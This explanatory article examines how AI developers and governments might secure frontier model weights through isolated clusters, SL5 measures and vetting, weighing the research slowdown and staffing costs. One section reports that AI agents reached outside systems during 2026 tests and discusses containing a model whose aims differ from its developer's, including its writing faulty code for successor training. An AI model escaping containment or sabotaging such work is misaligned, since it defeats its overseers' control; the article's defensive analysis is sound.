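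RAND's design for highly secure serving centres relies on one-way links and strict divisions between parts of the system. The centres run fixed software, admit few people and have limited connections to the outside. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergencies and pilot projects rather than for general use. A company with millions of customers could run its most dangerous model in such a centre and sell access to a smaller model from ordinary data centres.

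Thiergart and colleagues also expect the commercial pressure to export the best weights to ease once AI systems can do most AI research themselves. They argue that a developer will then gain more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it. If so, the weights could stay in the isolated cluster, as weapons data does. Until then, a developer that kept its best model from customers would give up revenue it needs to pay for the next one.

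### Keeping the model in as well as thieves out

Unlike a weapons simulation, an AI agent can act on its own, including by writing programs and using other computers. In 2026, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a July disclosure by Anthropic both reported that AI agents had reached outside systems during tests.

An air gap helps stop people from stealing the weights. It also helps contain the model by limiting what it can do, including through people who are allowed to use it. The open cluster has a direct route to the internet, so it would be the wrong place to test the developer's most capable agents, even if its tools and spare GPUs were convenient.

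Containment also needs a different kind of review. Livermore's reviewers look only for secrets, but reviewers of a model's output would also have to consider what a program would do when someone ran it elsewhere. Even if nothing left the isolated network, guards and encrypted drives would not prevent a model from writing faulty code that staff could then use to train the next model.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a model whose aims differ from its developer's as a kind of insider threat. They argue that defences against such a model largely overlap with those against foreign states, but their first draft defers measures specific to it. The draft does keep experiments that models write and run on machines with limited privileges, outside the Weight Enclaves. A developer would also need to decide who can stop an experiment and keep records that the model cannot alter.

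### Slower research and smaller staffs

No leading AI developers appear to have published a plan for dividing their work between an open cluster and an isolated one, but security staff at some of them have helped design isolated networks. In the May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described a group of about 40 people who wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. By March 2026, the group's technical side had grown to 100 people. The group thanked security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI in its draft, but noted that they did not necessarily endorse all of it.

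The main objection is that isolation would slow research down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' second-highest level of protection for methods includes a ban on AI coding assistants that run on outside computers, strict rules on foreign travel, and remote work only from approved places. At the highest level, researchers could not work remotely at all, might have to live on site, and could belong to only one of the most secret projects. The last rule is especially awkward because AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas.

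Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that recent progress in training methods has raised efficiency about threefold each year. As a rough estimate, if isolation slowed a developer's progress by a fifth, its yearly gain would be about 2.4-fold, and after one year it would need about 25 percent more computing than an unrestricted competitor to get the same result. The one-fifth figure is an assumption, since nobody has published a measurement of this slowdown at an AI company.

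Strict vetting would also shrink the staff. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, and some others would refuse the restrictions or fail the checks. Employees who leave take their knowledge with them, so a company might accept all these drawbacks and still lose its methods to a rival that hired a few of them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who disagreed most about measures that would badly hurt productivity. Both sides generally accepted that security was necessary and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular organization's secrets justified the expense. Experts from traditional computer security were more sceptical of shielded, soundproof buildings than those from the intelligence services, most of whom thought such buildings were essential against a foreign state.

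Supporters of isolation have several replies. Research inside Thiergart and colleagues' proposed network could still move fairly quickly, because the strictest rules on code would apply only in the enclaves. A developer could also keep SL5 ready and adopt it only when its models became valuable enough. The weapons laboratories have done research behind similar barriers for decades, and their staff generally keep secrets when they change jobs, though the law punishes a leak of weapons data more severely than a breach of a company's confidentiality agreement.

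The US government has so far concentrated on standards. According to a law-firm summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), NIST's draft on AI data centres carries out part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for highly secure sites. The programme for a NIST workshop (2026) included talks by RAND and the SL5 Task Force, and one by Lowell Wofford of Amazon's cloud business, "Can AI live in the Walled Garden?", which compared security in supercomputing and AI.

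### Where a government project would fit better

A government project could follow Livermore's example more closely than a company could. If it trained models only for defence or intelligence, it would have no public customers and could keep the weights on classified networks. It could vet staff through the existing clearance system. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be strong enough for SL5. A government project could also get encryption equipment certified by the National Security Agency and chips from factories approved for government work, neither of which a private company can normally buy.

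AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* considers how an AI "Manhattan Project" would be secured. The project would need its own servers with no outside connection, and people to check its computers for compromised parts. AI Frontiers expects it to be more secure than most existing government facilities for secret intelligence. Nevo has a less drastic plan, in which the government would develop SL5 tools that companies could use.

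An open companion cluster would help a government project test software and train new staff, as Tuolumne helps Livermore. But the project would still have to run most of its experiments in isolation, and with fewer people, because clearances normally go only to US citizens. Many of the researchers who know how to train the largest models work for private companies, and some could not get a clearance.
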